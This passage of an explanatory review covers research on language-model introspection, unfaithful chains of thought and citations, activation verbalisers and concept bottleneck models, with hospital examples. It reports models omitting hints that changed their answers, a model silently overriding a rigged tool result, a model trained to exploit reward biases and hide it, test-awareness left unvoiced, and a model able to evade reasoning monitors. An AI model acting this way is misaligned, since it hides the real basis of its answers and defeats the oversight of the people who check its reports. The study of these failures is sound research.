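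This is evidence that the model's report draws on something internal. It also shows how the report can be wrong, since Lindsey had written the word in both cases. The model seems to judge authorship by how well a word fits what it was about to say, much as people infer where a memory came from by its qualities. If a colleague typed "pneumonia" into the model's answer about a patient with fever and cough, the model might well report the word as its own, because the patient's notes had already made it likely.

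Opus 4.1 did best with injections two-thirds of the way through the network in the first two experiments, but only slightly past halfway in the prefill experiment. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is several narrow mechanisms, each of which supports one kind of report, and he does not claim to have found a general ability to introspect.

### Replications in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so later studies used open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. Lindsey was on the team, so the replication is not fully independent. With the original prompt and two variants, the model detected a moderate share of injections and again reported no injections on control trials.

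The ability came from late stages of training. The base version of Gemma, trained only to continue text, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In another open model, OLMo, false reports nearly disappeared after *direct preference optimisation*, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

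Macar and colleagues traced the detection to two sets of features. One set, at a late stage, promotes the answer "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of injected vector and suppresses the first. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. Training a model to refuse requests also seems to teach it to deny having thoughts. When the team removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the model detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

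Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the answer than the right ones. Lindsey had seen a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it wrongly reported a thought on control trials.

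If a model reports only that one of its ideas has no source, a reviewer would have reason to be careful, but she would still need to know which idea it is. If the model then names one at random, she may discard a sound observation and keep the guess.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the test harder and more like a question about provenance. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one exchange, removed it, and then asked the model about that exchange. The model could not be reacting to an ongoing disturbance, and it had written nothing under the injection's influence. They recorded the probability of a "yes" rather than relying on the model's written answer.

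When asked directly, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in layers 58 to 62 of 64, and the last few layers then suppressed it. The model's denial was therefore poor evidence that the information was missing, and reading the activations would have been more informative than asking the model.

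The final layers also held information about which of nine concepts the team had injected. Perfect identification would take 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), and the best of 24 prompts yielded 1.66. The readout almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". With the best prompt, the model was no better than chance at saying whether anything had been injected, so information about the concept's identity can be present even when the model can't report the injection.

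Prompt wording had large and puzzling effects. Accuracy at detecting an injection reached 84% with a prompt that asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a page of meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as describing the injection correctly, so the model apparently could not tell what they had done to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A hospital that relied on such reports would need to test its exact prompt on its exact model, and retest after every update.

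### Self-knowledge or sensitivity to irregularity

In Lindsey's design, a trial is either normal or has an injected concept. "Someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are therefore true on the same trials, so a high score doesn't show which one the model is reporting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a "gaslight" condition that separates the two. They left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt, "You are obsessed with X," adding that everything the model wanted to say related to X.

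Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only options were "injection" and "no injection", with few false reports on normal trials. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed in the same way. The manipulation was in the prompt, where the models could read it, yet they failed to distinguish what came from the input from what did not.

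Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call *privileged access*. It must also come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Concept injection meets the first condition by design. The second is harder to establish, because a short program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect injections very well without representing anything about its own states.

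To separate the two accounts, an experiment needs cases where they predict different answers. The gaslight condition provides one, an unusual state without an injection. The reverse would be an injection that fits the context, such as "pneumonia" while the model reads notes about a cough. An anomaly detector should usually miss it, but a model with knowledge of its own states should still be able to report that the notes never mention pneumonia. Evidence about the mechanism would also help, such as a component that researchers could disable to stop the model's reports without affecting how it processes the concept. Singh and colleagues regard the work by Macar and colleagues as a first step in that direction. But the features found so far respond to many kinds of disturbance, as one would also expect of an anomaly detector.

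Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, and could also report sources correctly by using a shallow cue. A hospital reviewer would be satisfied with the shallow cue if it gave the right source every time, so a hospital does not need introspection in the strong sense. But the reviewer should worry that the models could not tell an instruction in the prompt from a change to their activations.

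Models' reports about whether they relied on the prompt or on learned knowledge face a similar objection. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured inside two models whether a learned fact ("Paris is the capital of France") or a contradicting statement in the prompt ("Rome") had the stronger influence. They sorted the strength of each influence into three bands, and after seeing a few examples, the models predicted the band better than chance. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them. The probes matched or beat the models' predictions, with accuracies of 48 to 57% against 42 to 54%. A model might therefore correctly say "I relied on what I learned" because it tends to know a lot about famous countries, without checking what influenced this particular answer.

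Training can make models far more reliable at detecting injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from detecting 7.9% of injections to detecting 95.5%. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false reports on trials without an injection.

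But the models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods. Gemma 2 9B detected 64 to 96% of those that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that did not. A model produces its own guesses through its normal processing, so there is little reason to expect such a detector to identify them. Learning to detect vectors also did not make the models better at resisting them. When the researchers injected vectors that pushed towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five fine-tuned models they tested gave the wrong answer more often than the originals did.

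### Who supplied the word

A simpler test is to ask a model which words it received and which it produced, leaving its activations alone. Psychologists call the human version *reality monitoring*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair task for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word was external or its own, and rate its confidence.

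When the question came immediately after the word, all six models correctly identified all of their own words. Results for external words varied widely. In one version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B got all of them right, while Gemma 3 12B got 48% right.

The perfect score is unimpressive for two reasons. First, the word was still in the context, in the model's own answer but not in the user's message, so the model could look up the source without remembering that it had produced the word. Second, a bias toward answering "my own" raises the score. A model that always gave that answer would get 100% on its own words and 0% on external ones. Gemma 3 12B, which scored 100% and 48%, must have answered "my own" in 76% of these trials.

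Many of the errors on external words began before the model was asked about the source. Models sometimes failed to copy the word and wrote a different one, which Ranjan and colleagues call a *reading hallucination*. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B did so in 63% of trials. If the user supplies "toast" and the model writes "bread", then "bread" has no clear source. When they had copied external words correctly, most models almost always identified them as external. A model in a hospital would make the corresponding error if it misread a laboratory value and then cited the laboratory for it.

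In a second experiment, the models worked through all the word pairs first and answered the questions about sources later in the same conversation. The advantage reversed. Without feedback on their answers, the models correctly identified 76% of external words but only 38% of their own. Most had little ability to tell the two apart and were now biased towards answering "external". One version of Gemma 3 27B got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Only Llama 3.3 70B could still distinguish the two fairly well.

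The more dangerous error for a system that rereads its notes is to treat its own guesses as something a user told it. People make the same mistake with similar word pairs. After the delay, confidence was practically unrelated to whether an answer was right, so it did not help to find the errors.

Telling the models after each trial whether they had been right raised their accuracy on their own words to 57% but lowered it on external words to 57%. Gemma 3 12B responded to the feedback by reversing its answers, calling external words its own and its own words external more often than not.

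The six models are fairly small or old by current standards, and larger ones may do better. The team also kept the software's default context limit, so the earliest turns of longer conversations may have dropped out of the models' input. But where a conversation log exists, a reviewer has no reason to ask the model, because the log shows who wrote each word and a short program could search it and answer every question correctly.

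### What someone believes and what is true

A medical file also contains other people's beliefs. If the referring doctor writes that she believes the patient has pneumonia, Scientist AI would record her sentence as a communication act. A language model asked for the source has to report her belief even when its own diagnosis would differ.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues built a benchmark called KaBLE to test such distinctions (*Belief in the Machine*, 2024; journal version 2025). They collected 500 true statements from ten fields, changed each one slightly to make it false, and used all 1,000 statements in 13 kinds of question. One is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes whether or not p is true, because the user has just said so.

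The 15 models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed that the user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. For example, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether a user believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, although the user had just said so. When James or Mary held the false belief instead, the models confirmed this 80.7% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true, but they did so less reliably for the user.

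*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) repeated this part of the test on ten newer open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. This reversal makes sense if the models were checking whether the user was right, since someone who doubts a false statement is right to doubt it.

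Nguyen and Salim call this *task confusion*, meaning that the model answers whether the statement is true when asked whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of responses mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. A third factor, such as how the question is worded, could affect both reasoning and accuracy, so the researchers also changed the instructions. The table gives accuracy on false statements, averaged over the ten models.

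| How the user put it | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One added instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models had evidently registered what the user said. The earlier KaBLE result is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than it first seemed. The instruction is also practical for a system that only has to record what each doctor thinks, but less suitable for one that must also judge the diagnosis, because that system needs to check the facts. It could first record the belief without checking it, then assess separately whether it is true. Even with the instruction, the models in this test got about one in five false beliefs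 wrong when the user said "believe" or something similar, so the record should include the doctor's own sentence.

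## Whether a stated explanation gives the real basis of a judgement

A doctor who reads "treat" will usually want to know why, and language models are good at supplying reasons. But an unfaithful explanation can read exactly like a faithful one. For example, a system that based its advice on the referral note could still give the opacity as its reason.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

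A model's answer can differ from the one its activations indicate is correct. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for such differences by training two linear probes on the same activations. The *knowledge probe* learns to predict the right option, and the *prediction probe* learns to predict the option the model will choose. The table compares the knowledge probe with the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which the probe and the model choose the same option.

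| Test | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 60% | 89% | 59% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57% | 76% | 62% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33% | 37% | 54% |
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 55% | 55% | 91% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 76% | 76% | 96% |

The probe did much better than the model on questions with a tempting wrong answer. On the mathematics questions the two often disagreed, but both were usually wrong, so their disagreement is weak evidence about hidden knowledge. On biomedical questions the gap almost disappeared, which is mildly reassuring for use in hospitals.

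"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The probe is trained on the right answers to similar questions in the same test, so it can learn patterns in that test's answers. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions, but Llama chose it in only 13 to 27% of cases. A probe trained on BBQ could learn to choose it more often regardless of what the model represents about the question. Most probes also transferred poorly from one test to another, as one would expect if they had learned such patterns, although a few transfers between similar tests worked.

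Park and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations with a method called KAPPA, which makes the smallest change that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. Suppose the knowledge probe scores pneumonia 2 and collapsed lung 1, while the prediction probe scores them 1 and 2, so the model is about to answer "collapsed lung". KAPPA changes the prediction scores to 2 and 1. With the best settings, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 57% to 74% for Llama and from 59% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Qwen wrote its own answers instead of choosing an option, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%. The signal that the knowledge probe reads can therefore change the answer, at least in multiple-choice tests.

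The mismatch was smaller in the larger model, with agreement on TruthfulQA at 76% for Qwen3 14B and 60% for Qwen3 4B. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can run this test on them. Where a mismatch occurs, it undermines the model's explanation. If the system answers "collapsed lung" while its activations favour pneumonia, its stated reasons probably leave out whatever led it to that answer.

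### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know in advance what caused an answer, so they plant a cause:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
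3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If 40 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of them, the score is 25%. Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, so a careful study also estimates how many switches would have happened without the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later, similar study, quotes 39% for both models. Both models left out the hint more often than they mentioned it, so an auditor could not conclude from a factor's absence in the reasoning that it had no influence.

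The later study found much higher rates, but they depended heavily on the classifier used. One classifier, a Claude Sonnet model, labelled 69.7% of the reasoning faithful. Another, which combined text patterns with a second language model, labelled 82.6% faithful. For hints about the user's opinion, the two results differed by 43 points. The difference may come from sentences such as "The user thinks it's C, but let me check", which mention the hint without admitting that it had any effect. Both classifiers ranked the models in the same order, so these tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them is faithful. The rise from 39% to 70% or more is not good evidence of progress, because the questions, hints and classifiers all changed.

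*Lie to Me* also found a gap between how often models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and how often they did so in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in openly available reasoning models. The gap matters because a busy doctor will probably read only the answer.

A hint that gives away the answer is unusually easy to leave out of an explanation, because using it takes no working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite such "unfaithfulness". A model that needs ten steps to solve a problem may have to write most of them down, where a reader can follow them. But the influences that worry hospitals are often as simple as the planted hints. For example, a model can adopt the diagnosis "probably pneumonia" from a referral note without any working.

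### Which written steps the answer depends on

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted all the steps after it. They then measured the model's *margin*, the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one:

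loss of confidence = (intact margin − corrupted margin) / size of intact margin × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50%, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after someone spoiled its reasoning. The table gives the average loss on two tasks.

| Model | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 21% |
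| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | −52% |

All three models answered at least 99% of these problems correctly, so the difference does not show in their accuracy. In mathematics, they depended heavily on the written steps. In the logic puzzles, Gemma evidently reached its answers some other way, and the steps interfered. A reader who took those steps as Gemma's reasons would be mistaken, even though every step was valid and the answer was correct.

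Ye and colleagues also report that corrupting a step does the most damage 70 to 85% of the way through a chain. They call this step the *reasoning horizon* and argue that later steps contribute little or do harm. Individual results varied more widely. In mathematics, the horizon was step 5 or 6 of 8. In the logic puzzles, it was step 11 of 16 for Gemma but the last step for Llama and DeepSeek, so for those two models the steps did not matter less towards the end.

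The method also makes a decline hard to interpret. If corrupting a late step has little effect, the model may have ignored that step, or the earlier steps may already have settled the answer. The models were small, and there were 100 problems per task. Each model wrote at most 30 tokens of its own, so the test mainly measures how models use reasoning supplied to them. It is some evidence that the last steps of a long explanation can contribute nothing to the answer, but it doesn't show at what point this starts in a current commercial model.

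A hospital could apply the method by changing "opacity in the right lower lobe" to "clear lungs" in the system's written reasoning and letting the system continue from there. If the system still advises treatment, the written finding was not necessary for the advice.

### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

AI companies rely on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and the reasoning does not have to be fully faithful for this to work. A *monitor*, usually another model, reads the chain of thought and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning is *monitorable* if it contains enough information for the monitor to notice the misbehaviour, even if it leaves out other causes of the model's behaviour.

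When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also showed that Astra was much less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones that gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

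OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It said this finding came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits METR's argument, since a model has less need to write anything down when a task is easy. But such a limit offers little reassurance about reading X-rays, which a capable model may do with hardly any written reasoning.

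Astra uses *looped transformers*, networks that pass their activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Their alarm did not necessarily mean that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

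### When a citation supports the answer but did not produce it

A citation seems easier to check than a chain of thought because the reader can open the document. If a system writes "pneumonia is likely" and cites Thursday's film, a radiologist can check whether the citation is *correct*, meaning that the film supports the claim. The citation is *faithful* only if the system relied on the film. The system could instead take the diagnosis from the referral note or from its training, and then look for a film to cite.

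Wallat and colleagues called this habit post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), an early attempt to measure it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. That figure comes from a model of that time and is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between correct and faithful citations still applies to any system that adds sources to its claims.

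As with any outside record, a correct citation is enough for a claim that the reader can check in full, but not for interpretations like those in Kosmos. Faithfulness also matters when evidence is withdrawn or turns out to be wrong. If the diagnosis cites the film but really came from the note, a record based on citations will mark it as unsupported when the archive withdraws the film, even though the system has no reason to revise it. The record will also not flag the diagnosis if the note turns out to be wrong.

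### Turning activations into sentences

Written reasoning and citations both come from the model under examination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that instead translates a model's activations into English. It consists of two further language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

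- The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of a few paragraphs.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector.

If h is the vector and z the description that the verbaliser writes for it, training reduces the average of

error = squared distance between h and reconstructor(z)

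The team reports what share of the variation in the activations the reconstructions explain. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never been trained on an activation in place of a word. The team therefore started by training both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbaliser more for descriptions that the reconstructor could turn back into the right vector, with a penalty to keep the text readable. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

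Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, so the team suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

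Another case resembles a false citation. A user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how features inside the network contribute to an answer, supported this account. A provenance record that linked the 491 to the tool call would have cited a result that the model received but did not use.

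In a third case, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

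The team also examined the descriptions for 50 tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them mentioned that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. More than 5% of conversations were counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. When the researchers made test questions more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. These comparisons support the tool as a relative measure, but the percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test.

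In the hardest trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the scoring of its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the tool could find this underlying motive without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. The tool did not help them find more of the model's individual quirks. Agents that could search the right part of the training data did well without the tool.

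### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate that hardly changes during training. The descriptions are more reliable on general themes than on details. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Readers can easily catch such errors by looking at the text, but nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking this way.

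Such errors can persist because the training objective may not penalise them. Suppose an activation has a strength of 3 for "lung infection" and 1 for "right side", and the average activation is zero for both. The variation to explain is 3² + 1² = 10. If the verbaliser often gets the side wrong, the reconstructor does best to ignore the side and return 3 and 0. The squared error is then 1, so the reconstruction explains 90% of the variation whether the description reads "infection in the right lung" or "infection in the left lung".

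Associations shared by the verbaliser and the reconstructor could cause a subtler error. Suppose the model under study encodes "fever and cough" but no diagnosis. The verbaliser might write "pneumonia", and the reconstructor might turn that back into "fever and cough". The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description included a hypothesis that was absent from the model's activation. The team acknowledges that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains. This is probably the tool's most serious weakness for a reviewer who wants to keep observations and hypotheses apart.

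The two parts could also develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code so far.

Anthropic's auditors use the tool's descriptions of activations to form suspicions, then test them by other means. They give more weight to claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to harm the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. The tool writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it is impractical to use it on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000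 tokens.

### What rewarding good answers cannot guarantee

It would be simpler to train a model to give honest answers in the first place. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on how far this can work when developers can judge only the model's behaviour. *Latent* knowledge here means knowledge about things that the person asking cannot observe. They define two properties of an answer to a question about some variable Y, such as the cause of an opacity:

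- The answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y.
- The answer is *honest* if it gives the value of Y that the system itself considers most probable, given what it has observed.

If the archive swapped the films without telling anyone, a system's report that "this patient has an opacity" may be honest but untrue. If the system believes the lung has collapsed but writes "pneumonia" because the doctor seems to expect it, and the patient does have pneumonia, the answer is true but dishonest. If the system assigns probabilities of 0.4 to pneumonia, 0.35 to a collapsed lung and 0.25 to fluid, the honest answer is "pneumonia", even though it has a 60% chance of being wrong.

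The proof assumes, in the developers' favour, that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it has observed. The models that described X-rays they had never received seem to violate the last assumption.

If a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly its true ones. This suggests that rewarding true answers will produce honest ones, but the evaluator who assigns the rewards can be wrong.

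Suppose a radiologist grades the system's answers and regularly misses patches behind the heart. The system sees such a patch and is 90% sure of pneumonia, but it has learned that she will call the film clear 95% of the time, so "clear" is much more likely to earn the reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. They call such a system an *evaluation simulator*. Random mistakes do less harm because the system cannot predict them.

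Their main theorem holds even if the radiologist is right about every film used in training. A system that reports its own best guess and one that predicts what she would say then give the same answers in training and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on films too subtle for her. A training method that is *indifferent* between systems that do equally well in training may produce either one, so no method of this kind can guarantee an honest system.

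Honest systems remain possible under the theorem, which gives no probability for either outcome. Real training methods may favour one kind of system. They might favour the honest one because it is simpler, for example, since a system that predicts the radiologist needs a model of her as well as of the disease. The theorem would also not apply if the evaluator never made a mistake on any film, but no hospital has such an evaluator. Removing the system's goals would not be enough, because Friedl and colleagues state that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

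Another option is to supplement behavioural evidence with feedback from methods that read a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. The knowledge probe and the verbaliser are obvious candidates, but both make mistakes, and a model trained on a probe's feedback might learn to change what the probe reads instead of becoming honest.

The theorem covers questions about the world, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Training a model to explain its own advice probably has the same problem, because a doctor who rates explanations can check whether a reason fits the X-ray but not whether the model based its advice on it. Planted hints are a partial exception, because developers know that the hint changed the answer and could reward a model for reporting it. The model might then learn to report whatever influences it, or only the kinds of influence that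 developers tend to plant, and its training scores would look the same either way.

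## What separation costs in capability

An explanation can be unfaithful because the network can base its decision on something else. Designers can prevent this by building the system in stages, so that the decision stage receives only the statements produced by the stage before it. Advocates of a shared representation expect such a system to be less capable, because it loses whatever the statements leave out. Engineers have built both staged and unrestricted systems for classifying images and driving cars, so there is some evidence on how much the stages reduce capability.

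### Named concepts, then a decision

In a *concept bottleneck model*, one network turns an image into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and a second network turns those scores into a decision without receiving the image. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be an opacity, fluid around the lung and loss of lung volume, and the decision might be a probability of pneumonia. If a radiologist sees that the "opacity" is only a fold in the patient's gown, she can set its score to 0, and the second network recalculates the probability of pneumonia, which might fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

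Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two steps in three ways. In independent training, the second step learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the first step's predictions. In joint training, both steps learn together, so the concept scores can shift to suit the decision.

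| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Separating the stages did not worsen predictions on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to grade arthritis. On the bird photographs, it lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that had appeared with other species in training, the joint model got 48% wrong and the unrestricted network 63%. Separation can therefore improve accuracy when the unrestricted alternative has learned a misleading shortcut, although Koh and colleagues warn that this depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

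Giving the bottleneck model the true values of just two of the ten knee concepts also lowered its error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Those values came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist working with the model would do. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the concepts from the unrestricted network, the probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If the important concepts are known in advance, training a model to use them therefore seems to work better than looking for them afterwards.

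The bird results overstate how well the design works, because the dataset gave every bird of a species the same 112 attributes, which makes the species much easier to identify. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, kept only 22 concepts. An independently trained model then identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid whose second step also received 500 unnamed numbers from the image. He considers incomplete lists the normal case, since labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept beforehand. Methods that find concepts automatically don't solve the problem, because they still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks in their own published evaluations.

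### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can also carry information about the decision that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose 100 films all show an opacity, and 70 of the patients have pneumonia. A second step that receives only "opacity: yes" does best by always answering "pneumonia", which is right for 70 films. If the two steps are trained together, the first can learn to output 0.95 for the films with pneumonia and 0.85 for the others, perhaps by detecting which films came from the emergency department's portable scanner. The second step can then answer "pneumonia" only for scores above 0.9 and get all 100 right.

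Every score still reads as "yes", and every "yes" is correct. But among these films, the true concept value carries no information about the diagnosis, while the score carries 0.88 bits, which is all there is. The formal definition of leakage into the decision compares these two quantities:

information in the score about the answer > information in the true concept about the answer

The radiologist then checks the films and confirms each opacity by setting its score to 1. For the 30 patients without pneumonia, this raises the score from 0.85 to above the decision threshold and changes the diagnosis to pneumonia, even though she has only agreed with what the system reported. Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a joint model trained to prioritise predicting the grade far above predicting the concepts, where supplying the true concept values slightly increased the error.

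*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. Several groups have proposed ways to measure it. The method in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) was validated mainly on synthetic data.

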